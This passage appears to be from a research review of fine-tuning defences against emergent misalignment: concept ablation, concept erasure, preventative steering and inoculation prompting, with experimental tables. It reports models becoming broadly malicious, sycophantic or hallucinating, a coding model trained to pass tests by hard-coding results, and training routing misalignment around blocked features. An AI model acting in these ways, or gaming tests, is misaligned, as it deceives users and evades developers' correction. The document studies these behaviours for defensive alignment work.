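The first three steps differ most from the original procedure. They use the adapter, which has learned mainly the unwanted trait, instead of a model fine-tuned on the real task. That model would have learned French as well as recklessness, so some of the leading components of its activation differences would represent French. Using the adapter also makes the comparison with Riché and colleagues' own method fairer, because that method uses the same adapter. However, the result doesn't test how well the original procedure separates the two traits.

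The method leaves a layer alone if none of its components is rated 70 or higher, so it could miss a trait that depends on many weak components. It also needs someone to describe the unwanted concept in advance, although a person reading the components in the original version could notice unexpected changes.

### Lifting the ablation or keeping it

A developer could instead leave the ablation in place permanently. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *MidSteer* that this kind of edit can be built directly into the weight matrices at some layers, so it adds no computation when the model is used. But permanent erasure tries to make a concept unavailable to the model, and a model that can't represent malice might also fail to recognise a malicious request. Concept ablation fine-tuning therefore tries only to keep training from strengthening the concept.

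The timing of the removal makes a large difference. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations reflected only what the prompt said about the speaker. Nadaf extracted a subspace from these differences, then removed it from the activations while fine-tuning the model on bad advice.

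| Subspace removed | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.7% of answers broadly misaligned |
| Persona subspace | Throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same rank | Throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace | Only when the fine-tuned model generates text | 36% of the misalignment removed |

The subspace was apparently much more important for learning the behaviour than for producing it afterwards. But ablating it during generation may also be a weaker operation than removing it during fine-tuning, and Nadaf's measurements don't distinguish between these explanations.

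He also tried permanently removing the subspace from the fine-tuned weights. The steering needed to push the model back towards misalignment was no stronger than before the edit. When he extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace he had tried to remove. These tests measured the probabilities of fixed answers instead of rating new ones. All his weight edits also used the same method to translate the subspace into weights, so a better edit might still work.

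### What linear erasure guarantees

Research on concept erasure describes more exactly what a projection removes. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the classifier's direction, and repeats. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) instead uses a formula to erase the concept in one step.

Its guarantee depends on covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. As Gaintseva and colleagues restate the theorem, a linear predictor can learn nothing about a concept from a vector if and only if every entry of the vector has zero covariance with the concept's label. For a concept that is either present or absent, this happens when the vectors with the concept and the vectors without it have the same average. Simple ablation makes the averages equal by projecting out the difference between them, so it already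 meets the condition on the data used to compute the axis.

LEACE adds the requirement that the vectors change as little as possible. Let δ be the difference in means, μ the average of all the vectors and Σ their covariance matrix. For a yes-or-no concept and an invertible Σ, the formula simplifies to

h ← h − (w · (h − μ)) δ, where w = Σ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

LEACE also subtracts a multiple of the difference in means, δ, but it uses w to set the multiple. Suppose δ = (1, 1), and within each set the first entry has variance 4 and the second has variance 1. Then w = (0.2, 0.8), because the noisier first entry is a less reliable indicator of the concept. If a vector lies at (2, 0) relative to the average, simple ablation moves it to (1, −1), while LEACE moves it only to (1.6, −0.4). With two sets of equal size and both methods applied around the same average, the average squared change is 2.1 for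 LEACE and 3.0 for simple ablation.

Gaintseva and colleagues prove that simple ablation is the special case of LEACE for data with zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Activations rarely meet these conditions, so simple ablation usually changes them more than necessary. LEACE also leaves the mean activation unchanged, which avoids the problem caused by setting a component to zero.

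LEACE guarantees only that linear classifiers can't detect the erased concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept, after rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction. Suppose half the malicious texts lie at −2 on some other direction, half at +2, and all the plain texts at 0. Both sets average zero, so linear erasure leaves this direction unchanged, but squaring the values separates the two sets perfectly. A language model's nonlinear layers could in principle learn to do the same.

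A concept can also be hidden from a linear predictor overall but visible within each task. If flattery raises an activation by 1 in feedback on essays and lowers it by 1 in answers about maths, the effects can cancel out on average. Because the model also represents which task it is doing, it could still use the activation. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) trained a separate linear classifier within each task class and found that low leakage overall did not generally mean low leakage within classes. A developer should therefore test an ablated model's activations separately for each kind of task and also use a nonlinear classifier.

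### Nonlinear erasure

Several methods try to remove what linear erasure leaves behind. *MANCE* (2026) describes two of them. IGBP trains a nonlinear classifier, moves the vectors towards the boundary where the classifier can't separate the classes, and repeats both steps. Obliviator maps the vectors into a larger space of nonlinear features and projects out the most predictive directions. Its output may have a different number of entries from its input, so the later layers of a language model may not be able to use it directly.

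Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, erase the concept with an autoencoder instead. The encoder turns a vector x into z, a version with the concept erased, and the decoder rebuilds x from z and the concept's label. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for any statistical dependence between z and the label. Because the decoder gets the label separately, z only has to keep the information in x that the label doesn't provide.

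They prove that perfect reconstruction and complete independence would together prevent any classifier, linear or not, from detecting the concept, while preserving as much other information as possible. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text, and it doesn't show that training will achieve either condition. If malicious texts are also usually angry, for example, anger is evidence of malice, so no method can keep all the information about anger and remove all the information about malice.

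Their main test used Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies. The aim was to hide the person's gender while keeping their profession, out of 28, recognisable. The table compares their autoencoder with Obliviator at similar levels of remaining gender information:

| Language model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy: autoencoder | Profession accuracy: Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
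| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The researchers treat 56% as roughly chance for BERT, so some gender information probably remained in the LLaMA vectors. They also tried to hide race in tweets, using dialect as a stand-in. On one task, the autoencoder matched the version of Obliviator that uses task labels, and on the other it beat that version when little information about race remained. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found a similar trade-off with a projection, where keeping fewer dimensions made the concept harder to recover.

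These tests used frozen vectors and classifiers trained afterwards. Removing a concept during fine-tuning is harder, because the rest of the network keeps changing and can learn to use any trace of the concept that reduces the loss. Simai and colleagues ran their decoder inside Qwen2.5-7B to make its text less toxic, but they kept the language model's weights frozen. For now, a linear projection is much easier to use in fine-tuning, because it takes little compute and keeps the activations the same size.

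### When the task needs the concept

Nadaf's ablation eliminated broad misalignment, but also the narrow task behaviour the model was being trained on. A score for how well the model followed that task fell from 0.902 to 0.000.

This result is less damning than it looks because the task was to give bad advice, and its score came from the same alignment ratings as the main result. Making every answer harmless would automatically reduce that score to zero. The subspace also overlapped with a direction for the model's ordinary assistant behaviour, so Nadaf checked whether the ablation worked by disrupting that behaviour. Removing the overlap from the subspace didn't change the result. But he couldn't determine whether the ablation had removed a tendency towards misalignment or the ability to represent a bad character at all.

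Other experiments found smaller costs. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, quote the original results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code:

| Training | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code on the trained task |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | not given | 39.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
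| Ablating principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Ablating sparse-autoencoder features | 2.4% | 87.3% |

Writing vulnerable code counts as success on this task because the model was fine-tuned to do it. Ablating principal components kept about 83% of the improvement on the task and removed most of the misalignment. Ablating autoencoder features kept slightly more of the improvement but removed far less of the misalignment.

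Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tested their own variant on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice. They took the direction from the weight changes of an ordinary fine-tuned model instead of from labelled examples. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, ablating this direction during training reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 1.3% and raised the score for following the training task from 2.28 to 2.85 out of 5. Ablating it only when the model was used reduced misaligned answers further, to 0.3%, but the task score fell to 1.18 and the model refused many more questions.

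They still object to ablation in principle. They think the problem is the new link between the task and the concept, and that the model may have legitimate uses for the concept itself. A model that reviews code for security holes presumably needs some idea of what an attacker wants. They therefore prefer to leave the activations alone and remove only part of the gradient.

SPLINCE is a different compromise. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes it as a linear erasure method that preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label. This could help if the task label and the concept often, but not always, occur together. If they always do, they have the same covariance with the vectors, so the method can't remove one and preserve the other.

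The French examples test ablation more informatively than bad advice alone. Riché and colleagues argue that if the wanted behaviour is narrow and the unwanted one is its broad version, any method that stops the model from generalising will seem to work. Speaking French should generalise, and it doesn't require recklessness, so if the model loses its French, the ablation removed too much.

### When the subspace is incomplete

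Ablating an axis close to a concept's direction can still leave much of the concept behind. If the cosine between the two is c, a fraction √(1 − c²) of the concept's length remains, which is 44% for a cosine of 0.9 and 87% for a cosine of 0.5. The gradient along the remaining part is intact, so training can strengthen that part until it has the same effect as before.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tried ablation at a single middle layer to stop fine-tuning from leaving recognisable traces of its subject in the activations. The traces weakened modestly, but substantial bias persisted in every model. Because the ablation covered only one layer, later layers could have restored some of what it removed.

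Gilligan-Lee and colleagues had a similar result with political bias. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on financial discussions from Reddit, 70% of which leaned right. The probability of a right-leaning answer to questions on other political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473. With their version of ablation during training, it still rose to 0.459, so the ablation prevented only about a tenth of the drift. The same method had halved misalignment from medical advice, so success with one trait is weak evidence that the method will find a complete subspace for another.

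A subspace that is complete at the start may also become incomplete, because Q stays fixed while the concept's directions can drift during fine-tuning, as the refusal direction did in Du and colleagues' work. Recomputing the directions during training might help, but it would require repeating the extraction and the ratings each time.

### Learning the behaviour through other directions

Even if Q contains everything the model originally used for a concept, training may produce the same behaviour by other means. *BLOCK-EM* found this with a related method, which penalises changes to a small set of internal features that cause misalignment. The penalty suppressed emergent misalignment at first, but longer training could bring the misalignment back. Tracing the causes suggested that earlier layers had begun to route the behaviour around the blocked features.

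Similar failures have occurred with other methods. Nadaf recounts that the original persona vector researchers tried penalizing a trait's direction, but that the model learned the trait through other directions. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues removed only the gradient's component along a labelled axis, misaligned answers rose from 0.6% after one pass through the data to 3.3% after two.

Full ablation may be harder to get around than a penalty. A penalty discourages the model from using a direction, while ablation prevents the model from using it at the chosen layers. In Nadaf's experiment, misalignment did not return in a second pass after ablation. But he ablated a subspace with several dimensions across three layers, which may matter more than the choice between a penalty and ablation. He also tested only one model, and the ablation had removed the narrow behaviour too, so the second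 pass had less to build on.

A developer who relies on ablation should therefore train for longer than planned in at least one test run, turn off the ablation at several points, and rate the model's answers to questions outside the training data. If the unwanted behaviour returns, comparing activations before and after the ablated training may reveal the new directions. The developer can add these to Q and restart training, though each addition removes more of the space the model needs for the task.

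## Adding the unwanted direction during fine-tuning

Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction to a model's activations during training, whereas ablation prevents the model from using it. This is meant to let the model fit malicious training answers without becoming malicious, because the added vector already supplies the malice.

### The procedure

1. Compute the trait vector v from the original model, as the difference between its average activations in malicious and in ordinary answers.
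2. Choose a layer and a strength ε.
3. During fine-tuning, add the vector to that layer's activation at every token, so that the later layers receive h + εv instead of h.
4. Calculate the loss and update the weights as usual, but keep v fixed.
5. Stop adding the vector when training ends.

As a simplified example, suppose ordinary answers have a projection of 1 on the malice axis, malicious answers have a projection of 4, and v has a length of 3. Ordinary fine-tuning can fit the malicious answers by raising the model's own projection from 1 to 4. With ε = 1, the added vector already raises the projection to 4, so training doesn't need to change the model along this axis. With ε = 2, the vector raises the projection to 7, so training has to lower the model's own projection by 3. Once the vector is removed, the three models have projections of 4, 1 and −2. In real training, the model can also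 fit the answers by changing other directions or later layers.

Strengths vary between studies. Grant and colleagues mostly use ε = 2, while Riché and colleagues tried 1 and 5 in their own version.

### Adding in training or subtracting in use

The older approach is to subtract εv whenever the finished model generates text. The researchers who developed preventative steering compared the two by teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. A new fact looks much like a made-up one to the model, so learning many new facts could make it more likely to invent things. The researchers wrote 20 question-and-answer versions of each fact and steered at every layer.

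Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Both kinds of steering could bring the hallucination score back down to its original level of about 20. At that level, accuracy was 37% when the vector was subtracted after training and 79% when it was added during training (preventative steering). Subtraction also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while preventative steering hardly changed them. Perhaps subtraction suppresses whatever stating new facts and making things up have in common, even when the model is right.

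*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* tested subtraction on a much easier task than preventative steering, so its results can't show which method is better, though they seem to favour subtraction. The researchers subtracted the vector from the original models, which started with sycophancy and hallucination rates of 4% to 34%. They used preventative steering while training on data that otherwise raised those rates to between 89% and 100%. Subtraction brought both traits below 6% in all three models tested, usually without making the answers incoherent.

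### Asking for the trait in words

Inoculation prompting uses an instruction instead of a vector. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, leaves the training answers unchanged, and removes the request when people use the model. Wichers and colleagues put the request in the user's message because putting it in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) reduced the model's capabilities more.

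In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on programming answers that passed the visible test by hard-coding its expected result. During training, the inoculation prompts asked for code that would pass only that test. When later used without these prompts, the model cheated less and wrote correct solutions more often than after ordinary fine-tuning. After training with two of the four prompts, it even solved more problems than before fine-tuning, although every training answer had cheated. The researchers think it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

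The prompt's wording matters a great deal. In another experiment, the user was always right and the training answers always agreed. Telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy, but changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit. Prompts that included a request for praise reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce agreement with wrong answers.

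Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing a prompt by checking how strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning. In four tests, this strength correlated with protection at between 0.57 and 0.90. The check didn't help with the programming model, because none of the prompts made that model cheat before fine-tuning.

A less sycophantic model doesn't necessarily give better answers. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the task to prevent shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely both rejected the user's mistake and gave the right answer.

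Inoculated models may also still have the trait. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with a prompt describing a malicious assistant. The model behaved normally by default, but the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought out broad misalignment. Prompts about writing code, even secure code, also brought out some misalignment. The inoculation had evidently changed when the model showed the trait but had not kept the model from learning it.

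### Malicious training data

Grant and colleagues compared the two defences on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained low-rank adapters for three passes through 4,681 conversations, either adding the "evil" vector at layer 20 with ε = 2 or giving each example one of three inoculation prompts at random. After training, each model answered each of 20 questions ten times without either defence, and GPT-4.1-mini rated how evil the answers were.

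The training answers came in two strengths. Asked how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, the moderately malicious answer recommends exploiting the person's emotional weak points. The strongly malicious one recommends psychological abuse to break their resistance. The researchers also retrained models that had already become malicious:

| Starting model | Training data | Undefended | Steering | Three prompts |
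|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Moderately malicious | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Original | Strongly malicious | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Moderately malicious (34.3) | Moderately malicious | 30.3 | 2.1 | 29.9 |
| Strongly malicious (91.7) | Strongly malicious | 91.4 | 30.4 | 90.7 |

Both defences almost completely prevented the trait on the moderate data, but not on the strong data. Malice scores there averaged near 30 but varied between answers, with 30% of answers scoring 50 or more under steering and 36% under prompting. The steered model's score levelled off early in training, while the prompted model's kept rising, so longer training might favour steering.

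The methods differed much more when the model was already malicious. In the strongly malicious model, steering lowered the score by 61.0 points relative to further undefended training, while the prompts lowered it by 0.7. Stronger steering lowered the score more, by 8.9 points at ε = 0.5 and 88.4 at ε = 9. At each strength, the final score was about the same whether or not the model had started out malicious.

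The vector's content matters. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the malice that undefended training produced, and a sycophancy vector left 95%. Neutral prompts and random facts were just as ineffective. Prompts asking for sycophancy left 66% on average, but final scores for individual prompts ranged from 12.1 to 84.0.

The scores also depended on the system prompt. The researchers had trained and tested the models with "You are an LLM chatbot." When they tested with Qwen's default prompt instead, the score on the strong data fell from 33.3 to 4.8 with steering and from 31.6 to 1.2 with inoculation. The undefended model's score fell by only 6.7 points. A developer who tests a defended model under one system prompt could therefore miss malice that appears under another.

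### The cost to harmless habits

A stronger defence would have blocked more malice, but also more of everything else the model could learn. To measure this side effect, Grant and colleagues converted the strongly malicious answers to capital letters. A selective defence should let the model learn to write in capitals without becoming malicious.

On the questions used for calibration, the undefended model wrote 99.4% of its letters in capitals. The researchers looked for the smallest set of prompts that preserved at least half of this habit, which turned out to be three prompts, with 54.8% capitals. They then chose the steering strength with the closest result, ε = 2, with 50.8%. So even the main settings blocked about half of a harmless habit. These are the results on the main test questions:

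| Defence | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Steering, ε = 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, ε = 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| Steering, ε = 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, ε = 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, ε = 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| One prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Three prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| Five prompts | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| Ten prompts | 81.4 | 97.3% |

No setting both blocked nearly all the malice and preserved most of the capitals. Steering preserved slightly more capitals at similar levels of malice.

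With other traits, steering can be much more selective. When the researchers treated the capitals as the unwanted trait and Spanish as the harmless one, steering at ε = 1 eliminated the capitals and had almost no effect on Spanish. Inoculation blocked both traits, no matter how many prompts were used.

Prompting looks worse here partly because of the training recipe. Tan and colleagues had reported that asking for Spanish during training suppressed Spanish while the model still learned capitals. Grant and colleagues reproduced this on translated answers only after changing their training recipe. When the loss covered all tokens, the model learned 35% of the capitals it learned without a defence. This rose to 92% when the loss covered only answer tokens, and to 98% with Tan and colleagues' full recipe. Even with the full recipe, it fell to 58% when the training data used the model's own Spanish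 answers instead of translations.

The loss setting also affected results on the malicious data. When the loss counted only answer tokens, three prompts reduced the evil score to 23.9 and let through 75.1% of the capitals on the calibration questions. Steering at ε = 2 gave a score of 33.9. The near-tie in the main experiment therefore depends on training details that have little to do with malice.

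### One prompt or several

Earlier work on inoculation mostly used a single fixed prompt, which defends far better than a varied set. After training on the strongly malicious data, the evil score was 1.7 with one prompt, 31.6 with three and 75.7 with ten. The larger sets didn't do worse simply because their prompts were weaker. On sycophantic data, nine prompts each used alone gave an average score of 5.6, compared with 41.1 for a set of three and 94.1 without a defence.

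When every training example contains the same sentence, the model can learn to behave badly only when that sentence is present. More of the behaviour carries over to ordinary prompts when the wording varies, probably because the sentence is then a less reliable cue. Grant and colleagues found that the set and the single prompts had similar effects on individual training steps, so the difference probably builds up over many steps.

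Riché and Warncke (2026) call this kind of learning conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They report that a fixed prompt can tie a trait to the training context even if the prompt's content is arbitrary, and that standard inoculation can suppress wanted traits in the same way. They also found that rephrasing the prompt sometimes restores the wanted traits but often greatly weakens the defence against unwanted ones.

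Consistency can't be the whole explanation, because fixed neutral prompts barely helped in Grant and colleagues' experiments. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found that prompts asking for the trait worked better than placebo prompts. In its three 6.9-billion-parameter models, the strongest prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

A prompt may need to account for some of the traits the answers share before the model associates the other shared traits with that prompt. This would explain why a single prompt asking for malice also blocked capitals, and why a prompt asking only for capitals reduced malice to 18% of its level without a defense.

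A single prompt does little to reduce the trait in a model that already has it, but prompting works much better at preventing the trait. In the moderately malicious model, six prompts, each used alone, gave an average score of 25.5, compared with 30.3 for undefended training and 2.1 for steering.

### Hallucination and other models

Grant and colleagues repeated the comparison with other traits and models, adjusting the strengths with the capitals test where they could:

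| Trait and model | Undefended | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 |
| Pirate speech, Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Evil, Qwen2.5-14B | 92.6 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| Evil, Qwen3-4B | 90.4 | 42.2 | 2.2 |
| Evil, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 55.8 | 0.9 |

Prompting did much better than steering on Qwen3-4B and Llama, but their strengths weren't well matched. On Llama, the steered model kept 97% capitals and the prompted model kept 83%, so the steering was gentler. But even at ε = 9, steering only reduced Llama's score to 23.1.

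It was also difficult to compute a useful vector for Qwen3-4B, because the model refused almost every time the researchers told it to be evil. None of its 1,000 answers counted as evil. The vector computed from these answers separated refusals from ordinary answers and gave no protection. To get a useful vector, the researchers had to run Qwen3-4B on malicious answers written by Qwen2.5-14B.

Steering barely prevented hallucination, even at ε = 9. On Qwen3-4B, the hallucination score fell only from 99.2 to 98.5 at ε = 3, while prompting reduced it to 56.3. *Safety Side Effects* found the same weakness in three models, where hallucination stayed between 70% and 95% at the highest strength tested, ε = 3. Sycophancy fell further but remained between 28% and 76%.

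This seems to conflict with the experiment on new facts, where preventative steering brought hallucination back to its original level at a strength of only 1.25. That experiment trained the model on true facts, which probably encourage hallucination less than invented answers do. It also steered at every layer instead of just one, which may have strengthened the defence.

### Using the defence on harmless data

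Developers often won't know whether their data contain an unwanted trait, so a defence should be safe to use on clean data. Researchers tested preventative steering on clean data by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on correct medical answers and on answers the model had written itself. The evil score stayed at about zero with and without steering. Steering reduced sycophancy and hallucination from their original levels to about zero, and MMLU scores hardly changed.

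Steering can therefore weaken an existing trait even if the training data don't exhibit it. But a sycophancy score of zero may not be ideal, since a model could achieve it by disagreeing with users who are right, and MMLU wouldn't detect that.

Inoculation prompts also did little harm on clean data. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on the main tasks in any of their settings. Instruction following, which they tested separately, did not change after training on programming answers but declined after training on Reddit replies.

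General knowledge tests can miss other side effects of steering. In *Safety Side Effects*, adding the hallucination vector during training changed compliance with harmful requests much more than it changed hallucination. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, the compliance rate fell from 61% to 22% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 72% to 4% on Qwen2.5-7B. Training on the hallucination data had probably weakened refusals, so steering may have partly undone that damage. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects, and on Llama it raised the compliance rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single training run, so small changes like this one could be noise.

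## Why adding the unwanted direction can protect a model

Training with a malice vector can leave a model less malicious, and there are three main explanations for this. The vector may already account for the malice in the training answers, leaving less for the weights to learn. It may overshoot, so that training pushes the model away from malice. Or the model may learn to be malicious only when the vector is present, and behave normally once it's removed. These explanations make different predictions about the loss, the gradient and the effect of irrelevant vectors, so experiments can partly distinguish between them.

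### A one-number illustration

In this invented example, how well the model fits the training answers depends only on its projection on the malice axis. The fit is best at 1.0, and the model starts at 0.2. The training signal is the difference, 0.8, so ordinary fine-tuning raises the projection until it reaches 1.0.

If the developer adds 0.5 along the axis during training, the later layers receive 0.7 and the signal falls to 0.3. If the developer adds 1.2, the later layers receive 1.4, which is too much, so the signal becomes −0.4. Training then lowers the model's own projection from 0.2 to −0.2, and it stays there after the developer removes the vector.

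The table uses a loss of half the squared signal:

| Added during training | Signal at the start | Loss at the start | Model's own projection after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.08 | −0.2 |
| 2.0 | −1.2 | 0.72 | −1.0 |

Here, as the added vector gets stronger, it first leaves the model less to learn and then reverses the signal. The loss falls until the signal reaches zero and then rises. Adding 2.0 more than doubles the original loss but leaves the model with the lowest projection of all. A vector could therefore protect a model without making the training answers easier to predict.

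The link between the loss and the signal also holds in a real model. Steering replaces the activation h_t at every token t with h_t + εv, so by the chain rule

dL/dε = Σ_t (∇L with respect to h_t) · v

Training moves against the gradient, so the signal along the axis is s = −Σ_t ∇L · v, which gives dL/dε = −s. Adding more of the vector lowers the loss while s is positive and raises it once s is negative, so the loss has a local minimum where s changes from positive to negative. This holds even if the loss curve isn't a parabola, and the curve can have more than one minimum.

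Some evidence supports describing fine-tuning with one number, the distance a model moves along a single direction. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied fine-tuned models that generalised surprisingly far beyond their training data, and found that in many cases training low-rank adapters had essentially added a constant steering vector. But a vector can't replace every change to the weights. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that steering after a layer shifts both the layer's input and what the layer adds to it, while fine-tuning the layer's output weights changes only what the layer adds. A real model can also fit malicious answers by moving along many other directions.

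### Which way training pushes

Grant and colleagues measured the signal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any fine-tuning, using 200 of the strongly malicious training conversations. At each answer token, they computed the cosine between the reversed gradient at layer 20 and the "evil" vector, then averaged the cosines. A positive average means training would strengthen the trait along this axis.

| Present during the measurement | Average cosine with the "evil" vector |
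|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0122 |
| Neutral prompts | 0.0145 |
| "Evil" prompts | 0.0023 |
| "Evil" vector, ε = 2 | −0.0214 |

The vector reversed the signal, while the prompts only brought it close to zero. All the cosines are small because the gradient has thousands of dimensions and mostly points in other directions, but small pushes in a consistent direction can add up over many updates.

Adding a random vector of the same length also made training push against that vector's direction, even more strongly than with the "evil" vector. But without the random vector, there was almost no signal along its direction to reverse, and adding it left the signal along the "evil" axis positive. Training seems to counteract any large added vector, which protects the model only if the vector points in the direction training would otherwise have moved the model.

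These gradients are with respect to activations, whereas training changes weights. To check that the two agree, Grant and colleagues took a single training step on each of 100 conversations, removed the defence and measured how the activations had moved. Compared with an undefended step, steering shifted the movement at layer 20 away from the "evil" direction in all 100 conversations, and the prompts did so in 93.

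The final models also fit the illustration. Compared with the original model, the average projection on the "evil" axis rose by 5.7 after undefended training and by 2.2 after training with prompts, but fell by 7.0 after training with steering. As the steered model trained, its signal with the vector moved toward zero, from −0.0226 to −0.0040, while its signal without the vector grew from 0.0122 to 0.0308. Both changes match the illustration, where the developer adds 1.2 and the signal goes from −0.4 to 0 with the vector and from 0.8 to 1.2 without it.

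Such a balance would also explain why malicious and ordinary starting models ended up with similar scores at each steering strength, because the balance point depends on the data and the vector, not on where the model starts.

However, when Grant and colleagues broke the change that steering makes to the gradient into principal components, at most about 8% of its squared size lay along the "evil" axis. The rest of the change could also matter.

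### Forcing the sign of the signal

To test whether the direction of the signal affects what the model learns, Grant and colleagues changed the gradient directly. At every layer and token, they took its component along the "evil" axis and either made it push away from the trait, made it push towards the trait, or removed it. They trained for one pass through the data instead of the usual three. The table shows the resulting "evil" scores:

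| Training data | Defence | Gradient unchanged | Forced away from the trait | Forced towards the trait | Component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Malicious | Steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Malicious | Prompts | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary | None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

Changing only the sign prevented malice on malicious data and created it on ordinary data. The same changes along a random direction left the undefended model's score between 90.2 and 91.8. This is strong evidence that the direction of the signal can cause or prevent the trait.

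Forcing the signal towards malice also made the model less coherent. On malicious data, it cut the undefended model's coherence rating from 89.4 to 31.0. On ordinary data, the model that scored 97.7 had a coherence rating of 47.5. Forcing the signal away from malice did less damage, leaving a coherence rating of 81.8.

The last column shows that when the gradient's component along the "evil" axis was removed, the undefended model still became almost as malicious as before. So the near-zero training signal along that axis under prompting can't be what protects the model, and removing the component did not make the prompts any less effective. Steering did depend partly on the component. It lowered the score by 66.4 points with the gradient unchanged and by 46.4 points with the component removed, so about 70% of its protection came from something else.

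This is also relevant to ablation, which removes the same part of the gradient. Nadaf's ablation prevented misalignment completely, but he removed a whole subspace and changed the activations as well as the gradient. Removing one axis from the gradient alone is apparently much less effective.

A push towards malice wasn't always enough either. When Grant and colleagues applied this push on ordinary data, the highest score among reasonably coherent checkpoints was 98.4 without a defence and 73.6 with prompts, but only 1.0 with steering. On malicious data, the same push almost completely overrode steering. So the sign of this component doesn't determine the outcome on its own.

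These experiments also don't reproduce how steering behaves over a full training run. Ordinary steering moved the model's own projection from −22.8 to about −30, where it stabilised as the signal faded. The forced signal can't fade because the procedure reimposes its sign at every step. When the researchers forced the signal away from malice for three passes, the projection reached −859.8 and the model produced gibberish. Steering with ε = 100 caused a similar collapse, so the projection stabilises only at moderate steering strengths.

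### Whether the vector leaves less to learn

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a formal version of the idea that a defence "explains away" a trait. They describe the ideal result of training as

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · Π_i c_i(x, y)^{1/β}

Here π₀(y|x) is the original model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, c_i measures how strongly the answer shows concept i, and β controls how closely the trained model must stay to the original. If a vector or prompt temporarily supplies the factor for malice, training doesn't need to build that factor into the weights.

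Suppose the training data favour multiplying the odds of a malicious answer over a harmless one by eight. If a prompt already multiplies those odds by four, the change in the weights only has to double the odds. If the prompt multiplies them by 16, the change in the weights has to halve the odds, so training should make malicious answers less likely.

In the formula, each concept contributes independently. That looks doubtful for inoculation, since a single prompt for malice also kept the model from learning to write in capital letters. Bhalla and colleagues tested their methods on Llama-3.1-8B by adding traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence to a small share of its training data. Steering and inoculation prompting both substantially reduced the traits, but the same result would be expected under the other explanations.

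The loss provides a more specific test. If a defence accounts for the malice in an answer, the answer should become easier to predict while the defence is present. Grant and colleagues measured the average next-token loss on the malicious answers before fine-tuning:

| Present during the measurement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.703 |
| "Evil" prompts | 3.358 |
| Neutral prompts | 3.831 |
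| "Evil" vector, ε = 2 | 3.968 |
| Random vector of the same length | 3.938 |

The "evil" prompts lowered the loss by 0.345, which means they raised the typical probability of the correct token by about 41%. This fits the explaining-away account. But the "evil" vector raised the loss about as much as a random vector did, so at this strength it can't be protecting the model by making the answers more predictable overall.

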